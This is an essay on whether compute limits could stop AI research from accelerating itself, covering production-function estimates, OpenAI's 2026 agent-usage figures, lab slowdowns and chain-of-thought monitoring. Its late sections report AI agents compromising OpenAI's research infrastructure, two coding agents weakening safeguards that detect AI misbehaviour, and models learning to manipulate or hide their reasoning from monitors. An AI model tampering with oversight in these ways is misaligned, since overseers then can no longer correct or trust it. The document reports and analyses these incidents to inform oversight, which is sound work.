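The software company could buy as much AI as its engineers wanted, but AI laboratories are short of chips, which their researchers need to test ideas by training models. If AI could do any amount of the researchers' work while the laboratory's hardware stayed the same, the result might be a software-only intelligence explosion, in which better AI finds better algorithms, which in turn produce better AI. This runaway improvement would resemble recursive Moore's law without the faster chips. Alternatively, progress might stall because the automated researchers would spend their time waiting for experiments to finish.

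### The production function

Economists use an equation called a production function to describe how two inputs combine. The version with a constant elasticity of substitution is

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where Y is the pace at which AI software improves, K is research compute and L is research labour, which either people or AI can supply. Each of the three equals 1 at today's level. The weight α, between 0 and 1, is the importance of compute relative to labour. The exponent ρ describes how easily one input can stand in for the other, and determines the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ).

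If σ is less than 1, ρ is negative and the inputs are complements, so a shortage of one limits how much the other can add to the pace. With K fixed at 1, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L grows, and the pace can never exceed α^(1/ρ). If σ is 1 or more, the pace has no such ceiling.

Tom Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) gives an example with equal weights, fixed compute and ρ = −0.2. With ten times as much labour, the labour term is 10^−0.2 = 0.63, so the pace is (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.63)^−5, or about 2.8 times today's. With unlimited labour it is 0.5^−5, or 32 times. With the same weights and compute, other values of ρ give the following results.

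| Case | ρ | σ | Pace with 10 times the labour | Pace with 1,000 times the labour | Pace with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amdahl's law | −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| American manufacturing | −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| Davidson's example | −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10.4 | 32 |
| Borderline case | 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |
| Easy substitution | 0.5 | 2 | 4.3 | 266 | No limit |

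Amdahl's law is the special case in which ρ is −1. If a laboratory increased its labour tenfold, the results in the rows would differ by little more than a factor of two, so it would be hard to tell which row applied. With a thousand times the labour, they would differ by a factor of more than 100. Evidence from ordinary conditions is therefore a poor guide to what unlimited labour would do.

The value of α has a large effect on the ceiling, though Davidson treats it as less important than ρ. If a laboratory spends its money well, α equals the share of its research budget that goes on compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models, which suggests an α of roughly two thirds. With that value, Davidson's ceiling falls from 32 to 7.6, and ten times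 the labour gives only 1.9 times the pace.

### When progress would run away

A ceiling on the pace doesn't by itself decide whether progress accelerates, because ideas may also get harder to find. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combine the two effects in one equation:

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

Here A is the quality of the algorithms and dA/dt is how fast it improves. F is the production function above, and θ is a constant for general productivity. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects the next improvement, and λ, which is at most 1, is a penalty for doing research in parallel. Once AI can replace researchers, L grows along with A, because better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers.

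With the same φ and λ, growth in A can either explode or slow down, depending on σ. Suppose φ is 0.5 and λ is 0.75 (both figures are invented). If labour can easily replace compute (σ above 1), F eventually grows in step with A, and dA/dt is proportional to A^1.25. Each doubling of A then takes about 16% less time than the last, so if the first takes a year, infinitely many doublings fit into 6.3 years. If σ is below 1, F levels off at its ceiling, dA/dt is proportional to A^0.5, and each doubling takes 41% longer than the last.

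In general, a runaway requires φ + λ to exceed 1 when σ is above 1, and φ alone to exceed 1 when σ is below 1. Whitfill and Wu think the second condition is implausible, because if it held, human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI. The first condition has more support. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9, in three areas of AI research, for the ratio λ/(1 − φ), which has to exceed 1. The ratio is 1.5 in the invented example.

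### Two estimates from the same data

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from what laboratories bought. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They count 27 firm-years (one firm in one year), although the dates they give for the four firms add up to 25. They assume that a firm wants a given amount of research as cheaply as possible. When wages rise relative to the price of computing, such a firm will use more compute per employee if compute can take the place of people. In logarithms,

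ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant

where H is the number of employees, w is the wage and r is the price of computing. If wages double relative to that price and σ is 2.58, compute per employee rises sixfold. If σ is zero, it stays the same.

Computing became much cheaper relative to wages over the decade, and the laboratories used far more of it per employee. From this, Whitfill and Wu estimate that the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 2.58, which means that labour and compute can easily replace each other. On this estimate, a shortage of compute would not stop a software-only explosion.

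Whitfill and Wu's other version counts experiments instead of raw compute, because as models get bigger, an experiment may also have to get bigger to show anything about the best models. They divide a firm's research compute by the compute used to train its models, which gives the number of near-frontier experiments the firm can run. They then multiply this by a constant for how far researchers can generalise from smaller tests. In this version, the estimate of σ is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is not statistically different from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

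The two versions give different results because the price of the non-human input falls in one and rises in the other. If the price of computing halves while the largest training run becomes ten times bigger, a given amount of computing costs half as much, but an experiment at a fixed fraction of frontier size costs five times as much. Laboratories bought more computing as it got cheaper, which is consistent with computing being able to replace researchers. They also kept paying for near-frontier experiments as these became more expensive, which is consistent with such experiments being hard to replace with research labour.

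Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute. The Information had reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and they applied this ratio to every firm in every year. They call research compute their coarsest variable. The fixed ratio is a bigger problem for the second estimate than this suggests, because if research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of near-frontier experiments never changes. Adjusting for training compute then removes research compute from the calculation, and the estimate depends only on how the number of employees changed with wages and chip prices. The employee figures cover everyone at the firm, including operations and product staff.

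Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates in several ways.

| Data or method | σ, counting compute | σ, counting near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All firm-years | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the dividing line of 1 and 2.58 is above it. With equal weights, 0.89 would imply a ceiling at more than 300 times today's pace. The estimate near zero is more stable but also imprecise, since the wider of the two error margins they report extends to about 0.7, the figure for American manufacturing.

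Whitfill and Wu recommend caution, and by September 2026 both were among the economists on a paper by Cunningham and colleagues that calls the findings inconclusive. The two versions differ over whether small experiments can show what will work in large models, and the data can't settle the question because they contain no information about this.

### What OpenAI spent its compute on

Epoch AI's breakdown of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 shows how rough the one-third ratio is. The ratio probably comes from documents that OpenAI gave investors, which listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for running models for users, and $1 billion for research, spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed that the research cost was spread over two years and put the full amount for 2024 at $2 billion, which makes the ratio two thirds. Because nobody outside OpenAI knows how it separates training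 from research, Epoch AI added the two, for a total of $5 billion. It estimated that the final training runs of the models OpenAI released, such as GPT-4.5, made up only about a tenth of that total.

Whitfill and Wu took their training compute figures from published models, so the figures cover only final runs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on everything else as on final runs, rather than a third as much, so Whitfill and Wu's figure for its research compute could be nearly 30 times too low. If the figure is too low by the same factor every year, the error is harmless because it changes only the constant in the equation. The error can also differ between firms, as long as the differences are permanent, because Whitfill and Wu allow for these. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found that final runs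 took 22.6% of this spending at the Chinese company MiniMax, 12.3% at Z.ai and 9.6% at OpenAI.

A ratio that changes over time is a bigger problem, and OpenAI's evidently does change. GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI, while OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. If experiments also took a growing share in earlier years as computing became cheaper, the estimate of 2.58 is too low. The 2024 pattern may also be out of date, since Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to about $50 billion of compute spending for 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025.

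The breakdown suggests that experiments are very valuable to OpenAI, if value is judged by what a firm will pay for. But the nine tenths also include generating training data and training models that OpenAI never released. A firm can also value experiments highly even if more or better researchers could manage with fewer of them.

### The argument over a compute bottleneck

In a post that Davidson quotes, Epoch AI argued that if experiments and insight are complements, an acceleration driven by software can last only until compute becomes a bottleneck. Researchers can't predict which ideas will succeed, and they need more experiments as the easy ideas run out. Epoch AI knew of no good estimate of the elasticity of substitution (σ) for AI research, so it used an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. It concluded that the acceleration would end before efficiency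 had improved tenfold. Davidson reconstructs the argument as implying a maximum pace of about six times today's.

Davidson regards this as the best objection to a software-only explosion but thinks manufacturing is a poor guide to AI research. Most such estimates come from situations where labour per machine varies by about a factor of two, whereas an explosion would multiply it by thousands or millions. They also measure the effect of having more workers, not cleverer ones. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if everyone at a laboratory were as good as its best employee.

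Economists find higher elasticities over longer periods, because firms gradually invent methods that suit whichever input is plentiful. Davidson suggests that fast-thinking AIs could reorganise a laboratory in this way within days or weeks, though this suggestion has less support than the rest of the argument. The software company took most of a year just to change how it reviewed code. AIs might be much quicker, but only if people let them make the changes.

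The most substantial reply is that the number of experiments isn't fixed even if the hardware is, because when algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. A sceptic can answer that only near-frontier experiments count, but Davidson points out that algorithmic progress has not slowed over the past ten years, even though the world could run fewer and fewer of these experiments as the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of chips.

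This is good evidence against an elasticity of zero, under which fewer experiments must mean slower progress. It is weaker evidence about an explosion, because the number of researchers and the size of the models were also growing rapidly in those years. Cunningham and colleagues cite a finding by Gundlach and others that better algorithms have helped large training runs much more than small ones. If that holds generally, algorithms that AI researchers discover on fixed hardware may bring smaller gains than those of the past decade.

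Davidson also considers a ceiling below ten times today's pace implausible, because there are many ways to save compute, such as running smaller experiments, improving their design and stopping failed runs early. But the two sides disagree about this ceiling, so the claim states Davidson's view more than it supports it. Davidson prefers a ρ between −0.2 and 0, which allows a lot of acceleration before compute becomes the limit. Davidson gives a 10% to 40% chance that AI could increase effective training compute (the hardware multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) at least 100,000-fold within a year without new hardware.

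### Bottlenecks between research tasks

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models research as many tasks, each of which a machine or a person can do. In this model, the effect of machines becoming far better at some tasks depends on how many tasks AI can do, how well it does them, and how much the other tasks slow the work. In Jones's main examples, the tasks combine as in Amdahl's law, and machines account for a third of research spending, a typical share across all fields.

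If machines became infinitely good at the tasks they already do, progress would be 2.25 times as fast. A third of the job would disappear, which by Amdahl's law alone would make progress 1.5 times as fast. The laboratory could then move the third of its budget it spent on machines to the remaining tasks, for another factor of 1.5. This second factor depends on managers moving the money and on the extra staff being as useful as the existing staff, which Brooks had reason to doubt.

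Having AI take over more tasks has a larger effect. If infinitely capable AI took over a quarter of the tasks that people do now, progress would be four times as fast. If it took over 90%, progress would be 225 times as fast. A tenfold acceleration is impossible until AI can do about half of the tasks. A laboratory with millions of genius-level AIs could therefore progress fairly slowly if people still had to do most of the other work.

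Jones supports the assumption of strong bottlenecks with a study of hundreds of scientific and technical fields, in which the median field was close to Amdahl's law. The study looked at differences between people in research teams, so applying it to machines requires a further inference. Jones also observes that a computer can run in a minute a regression that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced correspondingly.

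Jones expects much larger gains in fields that consist almost entirely of thinking, such as pure mathematics and software design, than in those that depend on experiments, such as drug development. AI research is partly software design, but OpenAI's spending suggests that it also depends heavily on experiments.

### Getting more from each experiment

Davidson's claim that better researchers can save compute now has some direct evidence. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave eight AI research tasks to 20 AI models and 24 human experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The tasks included selecting training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. Each model or expert decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, and the same AI programmer ran everyone's experiments. Each attempt could use one Nvidia H100 chip for up to 40 hours.

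The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert on each task, with a margin of error from 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt cost $282 on average for the model and $9,123 for an expert. Since December 2025 the efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before. In the production function, using compute 2.3 times as efficiently is like multiplying K by 2.3, which raises any limit in the same proportion, so Davidson's limit of 32 would become 74.

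Jaffe and Sherburn also tested whether more thinking could replace computing. They made an older model, Opus 5.0, keep thinking while it waited for experimental results. It began to write down numerical predictions and conditions for abandoning an experiment, and it searched the literature more widely. It became 1.38 times as efficient with compute, but the total cost rose by 53%. The margin of error, from 0.86 to 2.18, includes no gain, so this is only weak evidence that labour can replace compute in the way the formula describes.

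The gains look smaller by other measures. The quality of the models' final results doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration, so the recent improvement is mainly that models reach good results sooner. None of the 540 submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a newly invented component, but none of the experts' submissions did either. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the two models they tested became roughly half as efficient. Real research often lacks a clear score, but with so few tasks this drop could be due to chance.

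Results from a single chip also can't show whether lessons from small experiments hold for the largest models, the point on which Whitfill and Wu's two estimates differ. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* concludes from the limited data that a software-driven explosion is impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, and says nobody knows whether they must.

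Forecasts depend heavily on results like these. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of AI ability, made research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the actual gain has been about 9% per point since early 2025, using a figure for engineers' productivity that they consider too high. Jaffe and Sherburn also count the savings in experimental compute and find that the acceleration could then sustain itself over most of the plausible range, provided that AI directs all the experiments and no money goes to human researchers. It could not sustain itself if people still received a third of the spending and experiments took more than about 30%.

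### Where organisation enters the models

Organisation appears in Whitfill and Wu's equation mainly as λ, the penalty for working in parallel, which they do not estimate. In one version of Bloom and colleagues' chip study, doubling the number of researchers raises their output by 68%, which corresponds to a λ of 0.75. With that value, ten times the labour in Davidson's example would produce a gain of 2.1 instead of 2.8, and the ceiling would be 13 instead of 32.

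The single parameter λ has to cover duplicated work, meetings, and ideas that wait for approval. It applies equally to compute and labour, although adding chips doesn't require more meetings. As long as λ is positive, adding researchers always speeds up the work in the model, so Brooks's law can't occur. λ is also the same for people and AIs, although copies of one AI model might share their findings faster than people do, or might waste compute by all having the same idea. TasteVal can't show which, because its tasks required no coordination with other researchers.

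The models also assume that laboratories allocate their resources well. Whitfill and Wu rely on this when they infer σ from purchases. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) assumes that laboratories allocate labour and compute to maximise research output. Cunningham and colleagues accept that firms may misjudge this, in which case their spending shows only how valuable they believe each input to be. But Luan complained that nobody at Google could put enough chips on one job, whatever individual researchers believed. A model that counts only total chips and total staff would predict the same progress under Google's credit market as under OpenAI's more central control.

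AI systems that do research run on chips that could otherwise run experiments, which makes decisions about how to divide the chips more important. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. If a laboratory gives its AI researchers too many chips, too few will be left to run experiments and the researchers will have to wait for results, but if it gives them too few, it will run experiments that nobody has thought through.

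The equations also leave out waiting time. They treat ten chips for one day as equal to one chip for ten days, but Jaffe and Sherburn point out that the longer period gives a researcher more chances to learn from one result before choosing the next experiment. When the managers of OS/360 lent whole machines to teams for several hours at a time, programmers got much more done with the same hardware. In Whitfill and Wu's equation, such a change could appear only as an unexplained rise in θ.

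Cunningham and colleagues propose better ways to measure σ. A laboratory could give its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, which would be expensive, or vary only the amount of AI labour. The cheapest option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. Their answers would at least reflect the coordination problems of a real laboratory. But the three questions don't cover how much faster the work would go if the laboratory made better use of the researchers and chips it already has.

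## OpenAI's research organisation in 2026

Economists outside the AI laboratories have to infer what limits AI research from wages, chip prices and published models. In 2026 OpenAI released two sets of internal figures. In the first, *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September, the company announced that it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The second, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, followed on 18 November.

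OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure. It also chose what to measure and sells the agents in question, though several of the figures are unfavourable to the agents.

### What the agents do

By mid-August, agents in the research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June they had run for less time than people worked. The October average was 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). OpenAI measured running time, although Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described the August figure as three days of research output for each day that people worked. An eight-hour run counts as one workday whether the agent pursues a hopeless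 approach or completes a week's programming.

Spending is no better a measure of work. At list prices, the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day in mid-August and $2,400 in October. Willison (2026) found that the median had stayed near $150 into July and then rose sharply, and guessed that employees had just gained access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also lists a switch to more expensive models as one possible reason for the later increase. The heaviest tenth of users spent about ten times as much as the median, so a few people account for much of the total.

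Each active experimenter was running more experiments in August than at any time since OpenAI began keeping count in January 2025. OpenAI points out that its compute had also grown a lot, so the extra experiments may have needed the new chips, the faster coding that agents allow, or both. A count of experiments isn't enough to tell which, and it gives a ten-minute test the same weight as a week-long training run.

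Requests for technical help fell at OpenAI in 2026, which is the clearest sign that a delay had gone away. When research infrastructure breaks, OpenAI's researchers can ask other teams for help in an internal channel. The number of new questions there fell during the year, and OpenAI knows of no other human support channel that the questions moved to. Several teams that held office hours for troubleshooting had fewer visitors, and one stopped holding them. Like AT&T's engineers in the 1990s, OpenAI's researchers had to wait for experts. Agents now answer many of their questions, so more computing has reduced a delay that depended on when a colleague was free. OpenAI hasn't published how many hours this saves.

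Agents did very little high-level planning. OpenAI sorted their work using a scheme from Epoch AI that divides AI research into deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. In January most of the agents' output was code. By August they were also giving a lot of technical help and monitoring training runs, but planning still made up a minimal share. That share is measured in tokens, the fragments of text that a model produces. Planning would probably be a small share of a human researcher's words too, because an order to abandon a project is much shorter than the project's code.

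When agents successfully completed tasks in the six months to July that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half of those tasks needed at least one human intervention. An agent that gets stuck at midnight may do nothing useful until somebody looks at it in the morning.

Researchers OpenAI interviewed for the November report complained about the agents' research judgement and about "AI slop". They credited people with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but said Codex had helped produce key insights for training the successor model, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas. The lack of planning seen in the August figures may therefore not last.

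### Success rates and the time they save

OpenAI's November figures are estimates of how often agents finish a task without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. If they learned to keep unsuitable tasks for themselves, the success rate would rise even if the agents had not improved. That would still save time, but it would not mean that agents could do twice as much of the research.

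How much time an agent saves depends on both its success rate and how long its work takes to check. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, checking the agent's attempt takes half an hour, and the person starts again after a failure. At a 23% success rate, handing over the task saves 11 minutes on average. At 46%, it saves 53 minutes. If checking takes an hour, the person loses 19 minutes at the lower rate and saves only 23 at the higher one. These invented figures ignore any usable work in failed attempts and anything else the person does while the agent is running, so the real savings are probably larger. But they show that doubling the success rate can much more than double the time saved, and that slow checking can cancel the gain.

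Checking results can be a serious burden. On 6 October OpenAI released a collection of mathematical results from an internal model. The Rundown AI reports that a day later OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. The customer-support software company dealt with a similar burden by reducing human review, but that would be riskier for a laboratory about to spend months of computing on an idea.

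Success rates also varied widely between kinds of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded without help in an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but in only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models and serve them to users. One reason may be that a monitoring agent has to notice that something is wrong, while serving code has to be correct, run fast and fit into a large existing system. The 25% includes only tasks that agents finished alone. They can still contribute a great deal to such code, as Codex did when it wrote many of the programs for OpenAI's Jalapeño chip.

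These agents can monitor a laboratory's training runs overnight, so no one has to stay up. The laboratory still needs engineers for most of the serving code, and better monitoring won't get a new model to users sooner if the model has to wait for that code.

### From activity to the pace of research

For an improvement to reach a new model, somebody has to think of it, write tests that can detect it, build the software to try it at scale, catch the bugs and work it into the main training run. OpenAI explains that a failure at any of these steps can hold up all the others, so it doesn't expect overall progress to keep up with the growth in code and experiments. It names two bottlenecks. One is whatever work agents are worst at, which takes up more of the researchers' time as agents do the rest. The other is compute, which OpenAI thinks may matter more as other bottlenecks ease.

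In a November survey, OpenAI asked 101 people what they would hypothetically give up to keep the most advanced agents for three months, which gives a rough estimate of the agents' value to a team. The median answer was 30% of the team's compute or 40% of its headcount. Losing a given share of compute would therefore hurt these researchers more than losing the same share of their colleagues. In the production function that Davidson uses, with an elasticity of 1, the two answers imply a weight of about 0.59 for compute, close to the two thirds that laboratories' budgets suggest.

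The same calculation implies that a team with the agents gets about 1.2 times as much done as it would without them, a small gain for 5.7 agent-workdays a day. The true figure may be higher, because people dislike trading away colleagues, even hypothetically, and some respondents may have imagined going back to older agents rather than having none. But the gap between 1.2 and 5.7 is so large that it would be misleading to treat the agents' running time as extra staff.

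METR's study of Anthropic comes closer to measuring pace because it looks at results rather than activity. In November, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on benchmarks of clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (margin of error 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. The Rundown AI notes that this was not a controlled experiment, that Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR found most informative, and that the gains may not carry over to research with vaguer goals. Even so, a rate near double is more believable than one that rises with the number of agents.

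### What happened to the chips under restrictions

OpenAI accidentally tested what its research depended on when it restricted that research in the summer. On 20 July, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company shut down a service that it needed for training, then restored it with much stricter controls. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning (in which a model learns by attempting tasks and receiving rewards) on the newest models it meant to release.

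Compute used for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted their work to the new controls, even though OpenAI had lost no chips. The teams had lacked a secure place to run their training and needed time to get used to the one they were given, so extra chips would have helped very little. The limit on this training during those weeks was organisational, but the company had imposed it for a technical reason.

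On 7 August OpenAI saw preliminary evidence that Astra might be capable of extremely dangerous cyberattacks, and required researchers to run it only in higher-security environments. Over the following week, the number of chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%. The number allocated to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall.

These percentages imply that, of every 100 chips doing this kind of work before 7 August, about 25 were used for Astra-class models. The restrictions freed 15 of those 25, and work on other models took up 13, so the total fell by only about 2%. Researchers also told OpenAI that they had found other uses for chips they could no longer use for Astra.

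If the researchers had already had all the chips they wanted, the 15 would have stood idle. Researchers evidently had work they couldn't do without more chips, which supports Greg Brockman's complaint that OpenAI never has enough of them. One week of data can't rule out that the other projects were about to grow anyway, but the timing makes that less likely.

OpenAI may have kept less than 85% of the value. It had given those chips to Astra because it considered that work more important, so the projects that replaced it were presumably ones it had ranked lower. Researchers also tend to use spare chips when offered them, even for experiments that are barely worth running. How much was lost depends on whether lessons from the other models apply to Astra. The same uncertainty about small experiments explains why Whitfill and Wu's estimates differ.

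The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* presents the figures as a measure of how little a safety restriction achieves, even inside a company that wants it to work. That is too harsh if the restriction was meant to keep a dangerous model in a secure place, since OpenAI could do that and still move the chips to other models. But the restriction was a weak way to slow AI research in general. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after imposing the restriction.

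### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the pretraining of its next model from November to January, although no incident had forced it to. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training. Anthropic delayed it by at least six weeks, mainly to have time to improve the model's alignment and the security that protects it from theft. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, adds that Anthropic was moving more than 100 technical employees to alignment and related projects from teams that make models more capable.

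*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, expects a far smaller effect on AI progress. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that in the group's model the delay postpones the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which the group thinks is a slight underestimate.

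The 42 days can shrink to two or three because Anthropic delayed one training run but did not stop its research. Its researchers and agents can keep looking for better methods, and the run can use whatever they find by January. The main loss is that they have to work with the existing model for six more weeks. Amodei and Lifland can therefore both be right, because a company can fall six weeks behind its rivals with one model while hardly changing when AI reaches a given level.

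The model gives longer delays for measures that apply repeatedly. Amodei proposed that laboratories wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop more capable ones, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests such periods in the AI Futures Project's model. Larsen and Dean, two members of the group, estimate the effect of limiting the share of compute that companies may use to make AI more capable in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026).

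| Measure | Estimated delay | Until what | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | 2–3 days | Dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks | Full automation of AI research | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | 37 days | Superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait for every new model | 126 days | Superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
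| 15% cap on compute for capabilities research | About a year | An intelligence explosion | Larsen and Dean |

The rows end at different milestones, so they are only roughly comparable. Waiting periods have a limited effect because, as Gould and Bostock explain, research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. A cap on compute is harder to get around. OpenAI's researchers could switch from Astra to other models in August, but a cap on all capabilities research would also cover those models.

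No past event has tested these estimates. A small effect from Anthropic's delay also suits the AI Futures Project's argument for stronger measures, since it wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible. OpenAI's figures for August support one of the assumptions, that researchers find a way around a restriction on a single model. Anthropic may behave differently, because it has been so short of capacity for its customers that it could use the freed chips to serve them, which would not speed up its research. The estimate for the pretraining delay also leaves out the transfer of staff. How much the transfer slows Anthropic down depends on whether the remaining researchers and their agents can keep the chips just as busy with equally good experiments.

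### Confidence in monitoring as the next limit

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that AI becomes more intelligent over several years because companies train it on larger computers, and that even the important new algorithms tend to come from those with access to compute. But he expects progress to be "increasingly bottlenecked by confidence in monitoring", meaning that laboratories will have to wait until they can tell what their models are doing.

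OpenAI relies mainly on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. During training, the company rewards the model for the outcome and tries not to judge the reasoning, so that the model has no direct incentive to hide a bad intention there. Pachocki gives three reasons that reading the chain of thought is becoming less reliable. A model's reasoning is now mixed with messages to people and other AIs, which OpenAI has to supervise. Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it. They can also solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning.

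This limit doesn't fit neatly under hardware or organisation. The decision to wait is organisational, but the laboratory lacks knowledge that neither more chips nor shorter meetings would directly supply. More compute can still help. The Next Web reports that safety monitoring at OpenAI already has a compute overhead of 20%. If that means each job needs 20% more computing than before, the same chips can do only about 83% as much research.

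According to EconoTimes, the total time OpenAI's researchers put into safety and alignment also rose, by 77% between January and September, the largest absolute increase of any research area. OpenAI attributed this to new hires, transfers and the aftermath of the July incident. In October it disclosed that two of its coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to detect bad behaviour by AI, so it now needs to protect its monitoring from the agents.

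Slowing AI development may not be enough to improve monitoring, because monitoring has so far advanced alongside capabilities. Reading the chain of thought became possible only when OpenAI built models that reason in words. Pachocki thinks the best argument for quickly training much smarter models is that the world needs them for defence against other AI. Kahn calls this circular, because the proposed defence against powerful AI is more powerful AI. Pachocki proposes using automated research to improve alignment and monitoring, while slowing development where confidence is lacking.

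His forecast also assumes that laboratories will wait. Unlike a lack of chips, poor monitoring doesn't prevent a company from training a model, and OpenAI released Astra three days before Pachocki published his doubts about monitoring models of Astra's class. He wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed "for much longer". He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until there were shared safety standards.

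If only one company waits, it risks losing its place to a competitor. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that temporary slowdowns were a good first step but that the leading companies needed "predictable, verifiable pacing". He also wanted them to use the extra time to build serious preventive controls, which he thought were still missing.
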